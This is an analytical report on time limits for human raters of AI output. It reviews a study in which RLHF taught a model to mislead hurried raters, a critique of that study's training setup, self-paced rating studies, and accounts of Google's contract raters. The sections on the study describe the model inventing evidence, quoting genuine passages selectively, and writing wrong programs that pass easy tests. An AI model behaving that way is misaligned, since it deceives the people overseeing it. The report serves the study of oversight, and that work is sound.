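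Wen and colleagues report these times to rule out that raters made less effort on the later model, and the times do rule that out. For programs, the raters also wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. But almost every judgment lasted as long as the rules allowed, so the times don't measure how long raters needed. Without the limit, a careful rater might have spent another ten minutes reading a more persuasive argument, but the recorded time would still be three minutes.

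The paper's examples suggest that extra time would have helped with some errors more than others. The later model often backed wrong answers with invented evidence. In one case it made up statistics on the economics of open-access publishing, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree. A rater can expose an invented quotation in well under three minutes by searching the passage. The model also quoted genuine passages selectively, and it takes much longer to find out that such a quotation is misleading because the rater has to read the surrounding text.

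When checking programs, raters often lacked the right kind of test. One wrong program passed all four tests that a rater wrote for it but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. It would have had about a one in 200 chance of passing four randomly chosen APPS tests. Raters wrote easy tests, without the large or awkward inputs on which such programs fail, and another ten minutes of similar tests would probably have caught little. Extra time should help more with reading the code, which is slower than testing. But the later model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters went back to relying on tests.

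### Where three and ten minutes came from

Wen and colleagues say that their time limit of three minutes follows two earlier studies, but neither used a three-minute limit. In one of them, the two-turn debate study, Parrish and colleagues allowed five minutes per judgment.

The other is *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). Visitors to that website type any question they like, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They vote when they are ready, and can keep chatting first if they can't decide. Chiang and colleagues describe no time limit. The figure closest to three minutes in their paper comes from a check on the quality of the votes, in which graduate students fact-checked pairs of answers with a search engine. The students took three to five minutes per pair on average, which is a measure of how long careful people took rather than a limit.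 The material was also much shorter, since answers on the site averaged 269 tokens, against about 5,000 for a QuALITY passage. Wen and colleagues suggest elsewhere in their paper that anonymous users of this kind may spend only about a minute.

The same check gives a little evidence of what careful work adds. The two graduate students agreed with each other on 79.4% of comparisons in one set and 89.8% in the other, while ordinary users agreed with them on 72.8% to 83.1%. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Those users could take as long as they liked, so they probably lacked interest in checking rather than time.

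Wen and colleagues cite *Revisit of automatic debugging via human focus-tracking analysis* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2016) for the ten-minute limit. That study gave 207 participants a set of 17 debugging tasks. *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful* (Xia, Bao and colleagues) criticizes it for using third-year students and toy programs of 17 to 500 lines with artificial faults. Debugging also differs from the raters' task, because someone debugging already knows that the program is faulty and looks for where, while Wen and colleagues' raters had to decide whether there was a fault at all. A rater who has found nothing after ten minutes can't tell whether the program is correct or the search was too short.

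Participants in other studies of similar work took longer. In Xia and colleagues' experiment, professional developers needed an average of 26 minutes to find and fix a real bug without help, and 11 minutes with a tool that pointed to the right lines. The bugs were in projects of 22,000 lines or more, so the comparison with the 2024 study is rough.

*Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper with the same first author, is a closer comparison. Thirty programmers tried to repair faulty model-written solutions to competition problems, some of them from APPS. The experts, several of whom had won olympiad medals, fully repaired 56.7% of the programs and took at least 68 minutes. Non-experts fully repaired 30% and took at least 74 minutes. Repairing a program takes longer than noticing that it is broken, so these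 times do not show that ten minutes is too short to judge whether a program is correct. But non-experts also needed 24.8 minutes on average to write their own solutions to problems that the model had already solved. One of the more reliable ways to check a program is to write another and compare the outputs, which could not be done within the ten-minute cap.

The repair study also plotted the quality of people's work against the minutes they had spent, which is effectively a speed-accuracy curve. Unaided non-experts needed 40 minutes to get their programs to pass an average of 68% of tests. There is no such curve for the judgments in the later study.

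Wen and colleagues describe their limit as "a decent yet not redundant time constraint", by which they seem to mean enough time but none to spare. The phrase appears where they acknowledge, as a limitation, that they did not compare raters of different ability. They also note that they covered only two kinds of task and asked raters only to judge answers right or wrong, when raters giving more detailed feedback might be harder to fool. They do not propose changing the time allowed when they discuss these limitations.

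### The dispute over the training

Chandna and colleagues read the study's code, reran part of its training, and found that the model had received only the first 482 tokens of each story during RLHF, less than a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o classified the shortened stories as insufficient to answer the questions in 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. The reward model received none of the story. A model trained this way has little chance to learn which answer is right, but it can still learn what a convincing argument sounds like. In the reruns, the model ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

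The critics then repaired one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, rewrote the reward model's prompt, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original.

They also put the shortened stories back while keeping the newer model and the other changes. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, but the original pattern, in which the reward rises while accuracy falls, did not return. Missing text therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the older model or the prompts must have contributed. Chandna and colleagues lacked the computing budget to find out which. They did not revisit the task-specific reward model, and they ran only small checks on the programming task. Those checks showed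 that around a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short, but they would be somewhat surprised if the missing text explained most of the effect on programs.

A longer version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. The team says that the reward models were flawed by design and that shortened inputs are common in widely used training software. It says it withheld the story from the reward model to imitate real supervision, because people with limited time cannot check a long article for every answer. The programming reward was likewise meant to imitate supervision by people with little time to write tests. The team therefore cites time pressure to justify its reward models, in addition to imposing time limits on its human raters.

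The reply has some support, because the study's reading raters had the passage for three minutes and did about as well as people who had never seen it. But the judgments behind the task-specific reward model came from people who had no time limit and, as the critics point out, had a tool that verified quotations. A rater who seldom catches an error also differs from a reward model that never can. If raters choose the right answer even 57% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a reward model that sees the story can learn from thousands of such choices to prefer right answers, but one without the story can't, however many labels it gets. A reader who commented on the critique objected that the paper had presented its setup as natural, and that other researchers had cited it on that understanding. The objection is fair, because the paper contrasts its own "standard, innocuous practices"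 with the artificial setups of earlier work.

The critics object to the explanation of how the model came to write misleading arguments, but they don't dispute that the original raters accepted more wrong answers after RLHF. They did not rerun the human study, so nobody knows how often raters would accept wrong answers from the repaired model. Their objection still matters for time limits, because a model that has not read the story has to invent its evidence, which a rater can expose fairly quickly. If it has read the story, it can build a wrong argument from genuine quotations, and raters limited to three minutes might miss more of those errors.

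### The missing untimed arm

The rise of 24.1 points is the difference between two models at a single time limit. The study had no second group of raters who judged the same outputs without a limit, so it can't show how much of the effect depends on the limit. The table gives three invented results for untimed raters, each of which is compatible with the 24.1-point rise.

| Wrong answers accepted without a limit, before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise | Implication for the 24.1-point rise at three minutes |
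|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 10% | 2 points | Nearly all of it depends on the cap |
| 20% | 44% | 24 points | The cap adds errors for both models equally |
| 10% | 45% | 35 points | The cap hides part of the effect |

In the first case, the model has learned to exploit hurried raters, and more time would solve the problem. In the second, RLHF reduces accuracy as much for ten-minute raters as for three-minute raters. The third is possible because three-minute raters already judged the earlier model so poorly that their accuracy had less room to fall.

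For reading, the most likely result seems to be between the first two cases. Untimed readers answered about 90% of QuALITY questions correctly, and a rater who knows the story should be harder to fool with an invented quotation. But those readers did not have a model arguing for the wrong option, so their accuracy probably overstates how well raters would do with more time. For programs, the time limit may matter less, because the raters' tests were too easy and more time helps only people who know what else to try.

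No published follow-up from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the human part of the study, with or without a time limit. A small repeat could use about 100 questions that both models got wrong, with one judgment per model on each question, for a total of 200 judgments. At 25 minutes each, enough to read the whole passage and then check the argument, the judgments would take about 83 hours and cost between $2,500 and $5,000 at the original hourly rates. Raters would need far less time if they answered several questions about the same passage, as the untimed readers did when Pang and colleagues built QuALITY. Even a second group with a ten-minute cap would show whether the gap between the two models narrows as raters get more time.

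## Studies that let raters take as long as they needed

Several research teams have let raters decide when a judgment was finished, and some recorded how long it took. These times are the baseline for judging whether a time limit would cut raters short. The averages range from about four seconds for a pair of video clips to nearly two hours for professional documents.

### Debate judges without a timer

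Khan and colleagues paid 21 judges $35 an hour to read debates between AI models. Each transcript had at most 900 words, and judges finished by giving a probability for each answer and explaining their choice. The team reports more than a thousand hours of judging and 6,476 judgments, or roughly nine minutes each, though the two totals may not cover the same work. In some versions, judges could also question the debaters, and then waited 30 to 60 seconds for each new round. Reading 900 words takes under four minutes at 240 words a minute, so judges seem to have spent more than half their time on something other than a first reading.

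The judges were wrong in 12% of debates. The team reviewed these mistakes and found that the judge had misread the debate or overlooked key evidence in a quarter of them. In two-thirds, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. A mistake could have several causes. More reading time could have fixed the judges' misreadings and oversights but not the poor quotations, because the evidence the judges needed wasn't in the transcript.

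Extra time can also be used to collect several judgments of the same question. When Khan and colleagues pooled up to six judgments per question, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 88% to as much as 98%. Six judgments at nine minutes each take 54 minutes. However, each judge read a different debate on the question, so pooling averaged out the debaters' mistakes as well as the judges', and the team could not tell which mattered more.

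In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges also earned an hourly wage, and they could prolong a debate for as many rounds as they liked. Sessions averaged about 1,000 words. Participants could log in and take their turn at any time, so the number of rounds is a better measure of a judge's effort than the hours between the start and end of a debate. Judges ended debates between two people after 2.7 rounds on average and were right 84% of the time. With a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, they took 4.0 rounds on average and were right 74% of the time.

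Continuing had a small price. A judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A well-calibrated judge who is 90% sure can expect a score of −0.47 before the penalty, and one who is 92% sure can expect −0.40. Another round was therefore worth its price if it added about two percentage points of confidence. Judges still stopped too soon. In a quarter of the debates that they got wrong, they had decided after a single round, and in another 8% they stopped immediately after changing their minds. Michael and colleagues suspect that the time and effort of another round was a cost in itself, which they had not allowed for.

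### Times from the collection of training data

Early work on learning from human comparisons used much quicker judgments. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors without special expertise two clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. Contractors took three to five seconds on average. At four seconds each, the 700 comparisons used to train one simulated robot would take about 47 minutes.

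The team assumed that contractors answered at random 10% of the time, since people make some mistakes however obvious the difference is. A random answer is wrong half the time, so this allows for 5% wrong answers even on the clearest pairs. The team did not measure the actual error rate, but the assumption shows that they expected some careless answers from people who had no deadline.

Judging text takes longer, mostly because of the reading. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI timed people as they compared summaries of book passages. They needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it, so a single comparison took four minutes. They usually made three comparisons per passage, which should lower the average to 2.3 minutes per comparison because they read the passage only once. The actual average was 1.8 minutes,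 possibly because the three pairs were drawn from the same three summaries, so raters already knew some of what they were comparing. A three-minute cap would often be too short for raters who get a new passage every time, but much less often for those who make three comparisons per passage.

A single comparison of book summaries took 1.6 times as long as reading the passage, and judging a debate took about 2.5 times as long as reading a full-length transcript. A QuALITY story takes about 20 minutes to read, so at the same ratios, judging one argument about it would take 32 to 50 minutes, while Wen and colleagues allowed three minutes. Raters probably need less time than the ratios suggest, since they can check one claim by searching the story and skipping most of it, but even a quarter of the lower figure would be eight minutes.

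Two other OpenAI projects from the same period paid raters by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they finished. Raters in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) compared summaries, and those in *WebGPT* (2021) compared answers that a model had written after browsing the web. The teams had no gold labels, so they checked quality by measuring agreement, which would be 50% if raters guessed. On summaries, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. On web answers, raters agreed with researchers 74% of the time and with one another 73%.

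Researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons of summaries, 80% of the easiest, and about 95% of those they had discussed together. Discussion takes time, but it also makes people converge whether or not they are right, so the 95% is poor evidence that taking longer improves accuracy. A majority vote of three raters matched the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater. Hourly pay had removed the raters' reason to hurry, but the team still usually collected only one label per comparison so that it could get through more of them.

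When workers earn a fixed sum per task, the recorded time may not be time spent working on it. In *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization* (2022), Mechanical Turk workers earned $1.50 for reading a document and rating summaries of it, and the recorded time averaged 13.5 minutes. But workers told the researchers that people on the platform open up to 25 tasks in separate tabs, so the clock kept running while they were doing something else. A time limit based on such records could look generous only because they include so much idle time.

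### Expert grading that takes more than an hour

Evaluations of professional work need far more time per judgment. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as producing a spreadsheet, slide deck or report. Experts in the occupation received the request and any reference files, ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work, and justified their ranking in detail. Each comparison took over an hour on average. An expert's first grading of a task took 109 minutes, according to OpenAI's monitoring software. The difference probably has the same cause as the savings on book passages, since an expert who grades a task again already knows the request and the files.

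Two of these experts agreed 71% of the time, about as often as raters comparing short summaries. The long grading time did not raise agreement, because the experts also judged structure, style and relevance, on which competent people differ. A low agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that raters were short of time.

Such grading is expensive. Each of seven models received nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, which makes 13,860 comparisons and, at an hour apiece, about 14,000 hours of expert work. Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated what review time does to the savings from using a model. If a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task when the result isn't good enough, the expected time is

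T = M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's working time, R the review time, w the share of tasks on which the model's work beats the human's, and H the time a professional needs for the task. The average H was 404 minutes. GPT-5 worked 90 times faster than that and had a w of 39%, so T comes to about 360 minutes and the professional works only 1.12 times faster than without the model.

Cutting the review to 30 minutes in the same formula raises the speedup to 1.44, which gives a company that uses AI for such work a strong reason to limit review time. But the formula keeps w fixed, which would be right only if a 30-minute review caught as much bad work as a 109-minute one. It also leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that get through, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge.

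Some comparable work in 2026 has used AI judges instead of experts. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to compare AI and human work on GDPval tasks. In a check with two other AI judges, pairs of judges agreed 72% to 77% of the time. Human experts agree with each other at a similar rate, but AI judges could agree because they share blind spots. OpenAI's automated grader matched the experts' verdicts 66% of the time.

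One medical study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), set a minimum rating time instead of a maximum. Evaluators compared two answers to a clinical question side by side on five scales. The researchers excluded ratings completed in under ten seconds to ensure evaluators had enough time to review both answers. Ten seconds is enough to read about 40 words. The rule removes people who clicked straight through, but someone who skimmed both answers for 20 seconds would pass.

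### Judgments of accuracy and judgments of presentation

All of these averages cover a judgment as a whole, but checking facts is different work from assessing style. Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, timed the two separately. Raters with a relevant education read three- or four-sentence answers to questions about climate change. They rated each answer first on presentation (style, clarity, linguistic correctness and tone) and then on scientific content (accuracy, specificity, completeness and treatment of uncertainty).

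Rating content generally took longer than rating presentation, even though raters did it last and already knew the answer well. Less predictably, accuracy was the quickest of the four content ratings, and tone seemed to be the hardest of the four presentation ratings. Few individual ratings took more than a minute.

Raters may have judged accuracy quickly because the instructions allowed a brief look at outside sources but advised against extensive research. Raters who can't investigate a claim have to rely on what they know and on any AI-written critique shown beside the answer. The scores may also explain some of the speed, since high ratings took less time than low ones and accuracy tended to score higher than completeness or uncertainty. Part of the time difference between high and low ratings comes from the form, which required raters to name a problem when they gave one of the two lowest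 ratings. But higher ratings were also quicker among those from three to five, which didn't require that step.

If raters take longer when they find an error than when they find none, those who miss an error will tend to finish early. The average time in a self-paced study then includes these quick misses, so it understates how long it takes to catch an error. A time limit set at that average would be most likely to cut short the judgments in which the rater was about to find an error.

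Bulian and colleagues also tested how many faults their raters found. They wrote 30 answers, each with one known fault, and had three raters check every answer, first without AI-written critiques and then with them.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| At least one rater found the problem | 83% | 93% |
| At least two found it | 60% | 77% |
| All three found it | 33% | 43% |
| Average rater's share of problems found | 59% | 71% |

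The last row follows from the other three, because averaging their percentages gives a typical rater's detection rate. Without help, educated raters missed about four problems in ten. This count slightly overstates the misses, since a rater had to tick the right kind of problem. In one case all the raters gave a low score for accuracy but ticked a different reason. The percentages are also uncertain because there were only 30 answers. Still, removing the time limit clearly doesn't reduce the false positive rate to zero, and a study with a time limit should be compared with what untimed raters actually achieve.

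### Why recorded times do not reveal the effect of a cap

Comparing the quick and slow judgments in a self-paced study usually gives a wrong estimate of what a time limit would do, because people spend longer on harder items. The table shows an invented study in which half of the items are easy and half are hard.

| Items | Time without a cap | Correct without a cap | Correct with a three-minute cap |
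|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 minutes | 95% | 95% |
| Hard | 6 minutes | 70% | 58% |

The cap lowers overall accuracy from 82.5% to 76.5%, and all of the loss is on the hard items. Yet in the self-paced records, two-minute judgments are right far more often than six-minute ones, so the times alone could wrongly suggest that extra minutes do harm. The climate ratings could mislead in the same way. Raters took longer on tone than on style or clarity and agreed about it less, but nobody would expect them to agree more if they had to hurry.

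Differences between raters can also distort the comparison, and may have done so among Parrish and colleagues' judges. Extra time seems more valuable than it is when careful raters work slowly, and useless when experts work quickly. Michael and colleagues mention that some of their participants worked much faster than others, and their judges also varied widely in accuracy.

Pace also changes over a session. In *Howzat?* (2024), a study in which participants compared hints for beginner programmers, the first judgment took about 75 seconds and the second about 50. Later ones fell gradually from around 40 seconds to around 20. By then participants had more practice and had seen some of the hints before, so their faster judgments could be just as good, but they could also be careless. At 238 words a minute, a person can read about 80 words in 20 seconds, and the researchers thought participants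 probably weren't fully reading most of the hints. They plotted each participant's consistency against their median time to see whether the less consistent ones were faster. Such a plot compares different people, so even a clear pattern wouldn't show that a hasty judge would become more consistent if told to slow down.

Statistical adjustment helps only with what researchers have measured, such as word count (as in *Howzat?*) or each rater's usual speed. It can't easily account for how hard an item seemed to the rater, which is often why the rater took longer.

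Self-paced times can give a rough upper bound on the accuracy lost to a time cap. If judgments take four minutes on average, with the long right tail that such times usually have (plausibly a log-normal distribution with a log-scale standard deviation of 0.6), a four-minute cap would cut off about 38% of them and an eight-minute cap about 7%. If the interrupted raters would have been right 70% of the time but had to guess between two answers instead, accuracy would fall by 7.6 points under the shorter cap and 1.5 under the longer one. The real loss should be smaller, because a rater interrupted after four minutes usually has some idea of the answer.

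The loss could exceed that ceiling for two reasons. A persuasive wrong answer can make an interrupted rater less accurate than guessing would. Raters who know about the cap may also rush items they would have finished in time anyway. Researchers can't measure this second effect from self-paced records, because those raters had no deadline. They have to give the same items to randomly assigned groups of raters with different time limits.

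## Google's contract raters and their task timers

Google does not seem to publish how long its contract raters get for each item. The available figures range from 60 seconds to 30 minutes and come from raters, reporters who interviewed them, and a few internal documents that reached the press.

Google's raters work for outside firms such as Appen, Telus and GlobalLogic. Google has used people to judge its search results since at least 2005, and the growth of chatbots has given them much more work. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) quotes a union organizer's estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors.

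### Two or three minutes on Bard

In January 2023, as Google prepared to launch Bard (later renamed Gemini), some of these raters began judging chatbot answers instead of search results. The Bloomberg report *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) drew on internal documents and interviews with contract workers. The documents showed deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer.

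Some raters had even less time. Insider reported limits of 60 seconds to several minutes for choosing the better of two chatbot answers, according to Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*. Raters said they guessed on technical topics because they could not research which answer was better. One said a 60-second task required three hours of research. Both articles give the shortest limits, from which we can infer little about the time allowed for a typical item.

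In May 2023 Ed Stackhouse, an Appen rater, wrote to Congress that the required speed could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. In June Appen dismissed six of its Google raters, citing business conditions. They complained to the National Labor Relations Board that the letter had led Appen to fire them illegally for organizing, and they got their jobs back before the end of the month.

That September, Stackhouse said that raters often had two or three minutes for an item that took ten minutes to verify, and that the times seemed random. Suppose an answer makes five factual claims that each take two minutes to check, and one of them is false. A rater with three minutes can fully check only one claim, so a rater who has no idea which is false has a one in five chance of checking the right one. An experienced rater can improve those odds by starting with the claim that looks weakest,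 but that doesn't help when the false claim sounds the most plausible.

Whether three minutes was too short also depends on what Google wanted raters to check. They judged whether an answer was helpful by criteria such as specificity, freshness and coherence. They also had to check it for inaccurate or misleading content, but only using what they already knew or a quick web search. The guidelines explicitly did not require a rigorous fact check for helpfulness ratings. One sample answer about Michael Jackson dated the film "Moonwalker" to 1983, five years too early, and the guidelines treated the mistake as minor.

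A rater who approved that answer followed the guidelines, though a researcher using a strict gold label would count the approval as an error. Some wrong statements therefore get through because of the rating policy, and a longer timer would not stop them. The policy is harder to defend for medical answers. The instructions also included an example about the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, and raters judged such answers without specific expertise. Google told Alba that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead.

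The limits for search raters were similar a year later. Allen, a search rater in Oklahoma, wrote in May 2024 that most of the results raters were given were by then AI-generated. Allen had a few minutes to label each one as good or poor, which was too little time for the job, and was told to check the facts by searching Google. If the search results repeat the AI's mistake, that check will confirm it, and a hurried rater has little time to look for an independent source.

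### Longer and shorter timers at GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Hitachi, started its first 25 "super raters" on Google's AI products in May 2023. Super raters usually have a master's degree or a doctorate. Ricardo Levario, one of the first 25 and a former elementary school worker, graded and rewrote AI responses and drafted detailed instructions that Google used to train its products. According to Fraizer, the company had about 1,800 raters in January 2025 and about 1,400 by that May, after layoffs.

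In September 2025 the Guardian published accounts from several GlobalLogic raters. One had ten minutes per item. Another had 30 minutes at first and later 15, for responses of about 500 words. Depending on the project, raters had to compare two responses, check their facts and sources, and justify their rating in writing.

A rater reading 240 words a minute needs about four minutes to read two responses of that length. Cutting the timer for a comparison from 30 minutes to 15 would therefore reduce the time for checking and writing by 58%, from 26 minutes to 11. A five-minute timer would leave less than a minute after reading.

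The Guardian also described a rater whose managers first said that quality mattered more than time, and later said to just get the numbers done. In *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army*, a summary of the Guardian's report, Tangermann mentions pressure to work faster on medical topics such as chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Raters without special expertise also had to verify answers about architecture and astrophysics.

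Later that month, WIRED reported five-minute timers at GlobalLogic. AWU-CWA and TechEquity had interviewed a contractor who worked on Google projects for GlobalLogic through a staffing firm called Digitive. The contractor checked facts all day, also with five minutes per item, and had a strict handling time that managers monitored closely.

Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic super rater and union member, gave a similar figure in an interview with the media organization More Perfect Union. He said managers did not want raters to spend an hour researching something they didn't know, and told them to ask Gemini, finish in five minutes and move on.

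A short timer can change the method raters use to check an answer as well as how thoroughly they check it. If a rater uses Gemini to check an answer that Gemini wrote, the model may repeat its mistake. AWU-CWA and TechEquity warn that training on AI-generated content can degrade a model, but losing an independent check would be a problem even if Google never trained on the ratings.

Google's five-minute timers could have existed at the same time as the longer ones, on different projects. AWU-CWA and TechEquity carried out their study between April and July 2025, before the Guardian's report appeared, so the dates don't show that timers fell steadily from 30 minutes to five. The only change that a single rater described was the cut from 30 minutes to 15.

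Some GlobalLogic workers also had to maintain 97% accuracy. This target doesn't necessarily rule out careless work, because accuracy depends on which ratings Google or its contractor treats as correct. Allen writes that Google determines the ratings against which it grades raters. On the much simpler task of comparing short summaries, OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. A score of 97% is realistic only if the graded items are fairly clear-cut or the scoring allows for small differences. Raters may also reach it by learning which ratings the graders expect, in which case the score would be weak evidence of how many errors they catch.

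In late 2024 Google also made it harder for raters to avoid unfamiliar items. It had encouraged them to skip items that required critical expertise they lacked, but now encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. Google defended the resulting data by saying that it wants feedback on many factors, Android Authority reported. A rater without a chemistry degree can judge whether a chemistry answer is well organized but needs longer than an expert to check its content, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that such raters got extra time.

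No report from 2026 seems to give new figures for how many minutes Google's raters get per task. Revature's *Entry Level Super Rater*, a job advertisement with an April 2026 closing date, describes a role on a "GSQ Project" in which all activity is timed. The job title matches GlobalLogic's, so the client may be Google.

### The union survey

The study by TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, covers far more workers than any of the press reports, with 160 survey responses and 15 interviews that averaged an hour. The union was supporting a campaign for better pay and job security at GlobalLogic, and it tested the survey on its own members before posting it online, so people with complaints about their timers were probably overrepresented.

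The respondents worked for at least 28 vendors. Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize employed the most respondents, but some found work on Mechanical Turk or Prolific, where many kinds of customers post tasks. The percentages therefore describe a mixed group of US data workers, and the study does not break down its time-pressure figures by client.

More than half of the workers with an AET often found it too short. That is at least 56 of about 110 people, or at least 35% of the full sample. If the 110 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way. How people came to take part is a bigger source of uncertainty, and no formula can correct for it. The survey also asked for workers' opinions and did not measure their accuracy.

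According to the interviews, a platform called RatersHub times each item on Google projects. One rater, who worked for Telus, checked whether YouTube videos broke the rules. The videos could last three hours. The rater spent ten minutes on an item with a five-minute AET and was paid for five. At $14 an hour, which some Telus raters earned, someone who took ten minutes on every such item would effectively earn $7 an hour, slightly below the federal minimum wage of $7.25. The Telus rater was partly guessing at how the system calculated pay, so not every Google project necessarily works this way.

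Raters also worried about losing their jobs. A second Digitive contractor called the AET "the almighty driver", especially after the layoffs. Raters knew their colleagues were hurrying too but could not tell whether they were ahead or behind, and some worked themselves to exhaustion. Another rater recalled the head of rating projects for Google telling people at a meeting that they would have no job unless they got their times down, because the contracting company had not yet secured the project. Only 14% of survey respondents found the metrics for staying in good standing completely clear, and 31% had been suspended.

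AWU-CWA and TechEquity do not explain how AETs are calculated. If an AET is based on recent times for similar items, raters who hurry will shorten it for everyone. If every rater took 10% less time than the current estimate, a 15-minute AET would fall to about five minutes after ten revisions. Skipping the longest items would lower it further. The contractor's worry about being in the middle of the pack would make sense under such a system, but there is no direct evidence that one exists.

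### What Google says it does with the ratings

Google told the Guardian that raters provide external feedback on its products. It said it combines their ratings with other data to measure how well its systems work, and that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms or models. Google gave Alba a similar reply in 2023, but added that raters used a sliding scale "to get more precise feedback to improve these models".

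Google can use ratings to improve a model without the ratings affecting it directly. In RLHF, for example, ratings are used to train a reward model, and they affect the language model only through that reward model. A company could call this effect indirect, although the ratings would plainly be training data. Google may instead mean that it uses the ratings only to compare versions and find weaknesses. Its published statements do not make clear which it means.

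Google's statements also concern ratings, but GlobalLogic workers produced other material, including Levario's rewritten responses. Developers can use such rewrites as examples of good answers for fine-tuning. If a rater corrects a response under a time limit, the model could learn to copy any error left in it. Levario's account makes it plausible that rewrites were used this way, but does not show which ones Google used or how long raters had to write them.

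Ratings could also affect training through an automatic rater. According to Business Standard, WIRED reported in September 2025 that internal documents suggested GlobalLogic was helping to train an AI system that could take over the raters' work. Tom's Hardware describes the system as a model for rating AI responses. Like a reward model, it could learn to miss what hurried raters miss. Google could then use it to evaluate new models or to score outputs during training. No public evidence shows whether Google has done either.

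The contractors Alba interviewed did not know where the answers came from or where their feedback went, so they cannot confirm what their ratings were used for. It is therefore reasonable to treat the reported timers as conditions of Google's human evaluation. It is plausible, but unconfirmed, that the timers also applied when Google's training data was collected.

Hurried ratings can greatly influence what users get even when they are used only to evaluate a chatbot, not to train it. Suppose two versions are equally good, but one sounds more confident and hurried raters prefer it 54% of the time. The margin of error is about three percentage points with 1,000 independent comparisons and about one with 10,000. Collecting more ratings would therefore make Google more certain of a difference in quality that doesn't exist, and could lead it to release the preferred version.

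Google and the raters also disagree about who is responsible for the pace. Google says its suppliers determine working conditions, including hours and the tasks they assign, while Allen says Google sets the time limits. Stackhouse told Alba that an automated system flagged raters for taking too long. Google disputed this and said Appen was responsible for performance reviews. Google does not deny, in the replies Alba quotes, that some items had three-minute deadlines.

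### How far the reports can be trusted

The table collects the main reported times in order of publication.

| Reported | Time per item | Contractor | Work | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 60 seconds to several minutes | Several possible | Choosing between two chatbot answers | Raters interviewed by Insider |
| July 2023 | As little as 3 minutes | Several possible | Auditing Bard answers | Internal documents seen by Bloomberg |
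| September 2023 | 2 or 3 minutes | Appen | Verifying AI answers | Stackhouse's own account |
| May 2024 | A few minutes | Not named | Rating search results, mostly AI-generated | Allen's own account |
| September 2025 | 10 minutes | GlobalLogic | Rating AI responses | Rater interviewed by the Guardian |
| September 2025 | 30 minutes, cut to 15 | GlobalLogic | Checking and rating responses of about 500 words | Rater interviewed by the Guardian |
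| 2025 | 5 minutes | GlobalLogic, through Digitive | Fact-checking | Anonymous union interview |

The documents behind Bloomberg's figure are the strongest evidence because they do not depend on anyone's memory of a stressful job. The other times each come from the accounts of one or a few people, many of whom stayed anonymous for fear of losing their jobs. Stackhouse, Allen and Lauzon gave their names, but all three belong to the union that helped publish the survey, so their accounts are not fully independent of it or of each other.

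Still, the accounts cover several contractors and more than two years, and all describe raters often having only a few minutes to check an AI's answer. Stackhouse and Allen also took a risk by criticizing the company whose products they were paid to rate. Such timers are probably not rare, though nobody outside Google and its contractors can say what share of items has them.

The figures cannot show that one project put raters under more pressure than another. Labeling a search result in three minutes may be easier than comparing two long responses and justifying the comparison in 15. Someone who answers familiar questions all day will also need less time than a new rater. Comparing the 30-minute and 15-minute timers is more informative because one rater described both, but the responses or instructions may have changed along with the timer.

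Stackhouse says that short times leave dangerous gaps, and Insider's raters admitted guessing, but nobody has published how many more errors raters miss with three minutes than with ten. Google and its contractors could probably find out, because RatersHub already records times and Telus scores its raters each week on quality-control items.

A contractor that halves a timer could check whether raters miss more errors by adding answers with known errors to the queue before and after the change. If the share of missed errors rose from 20% to 30%, about 290 judgments of these answers before the change and 290 after would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase. GlobalLogic's 1,400 raters could supply all 580 with an average of fewer than one each, and most of those involved would spend less than an hour on the work.

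## Handling-time targets in annotation centres and on gig platforms

Google's raters see the timer on an item but not how anyone chose the time limit. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues got closer to that decision by observing two annotation centers in India for 160 hours and interviewing managers who negotiate with clients. Their fieldwork predates ChatGPT, and the projects they describe involved video, maps and product listings, not chatbot answers. But much of the work was checking an AI system's output, such as a cashierless shop's bill before the customer was charged.

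### How a client and a vendor settle on a time

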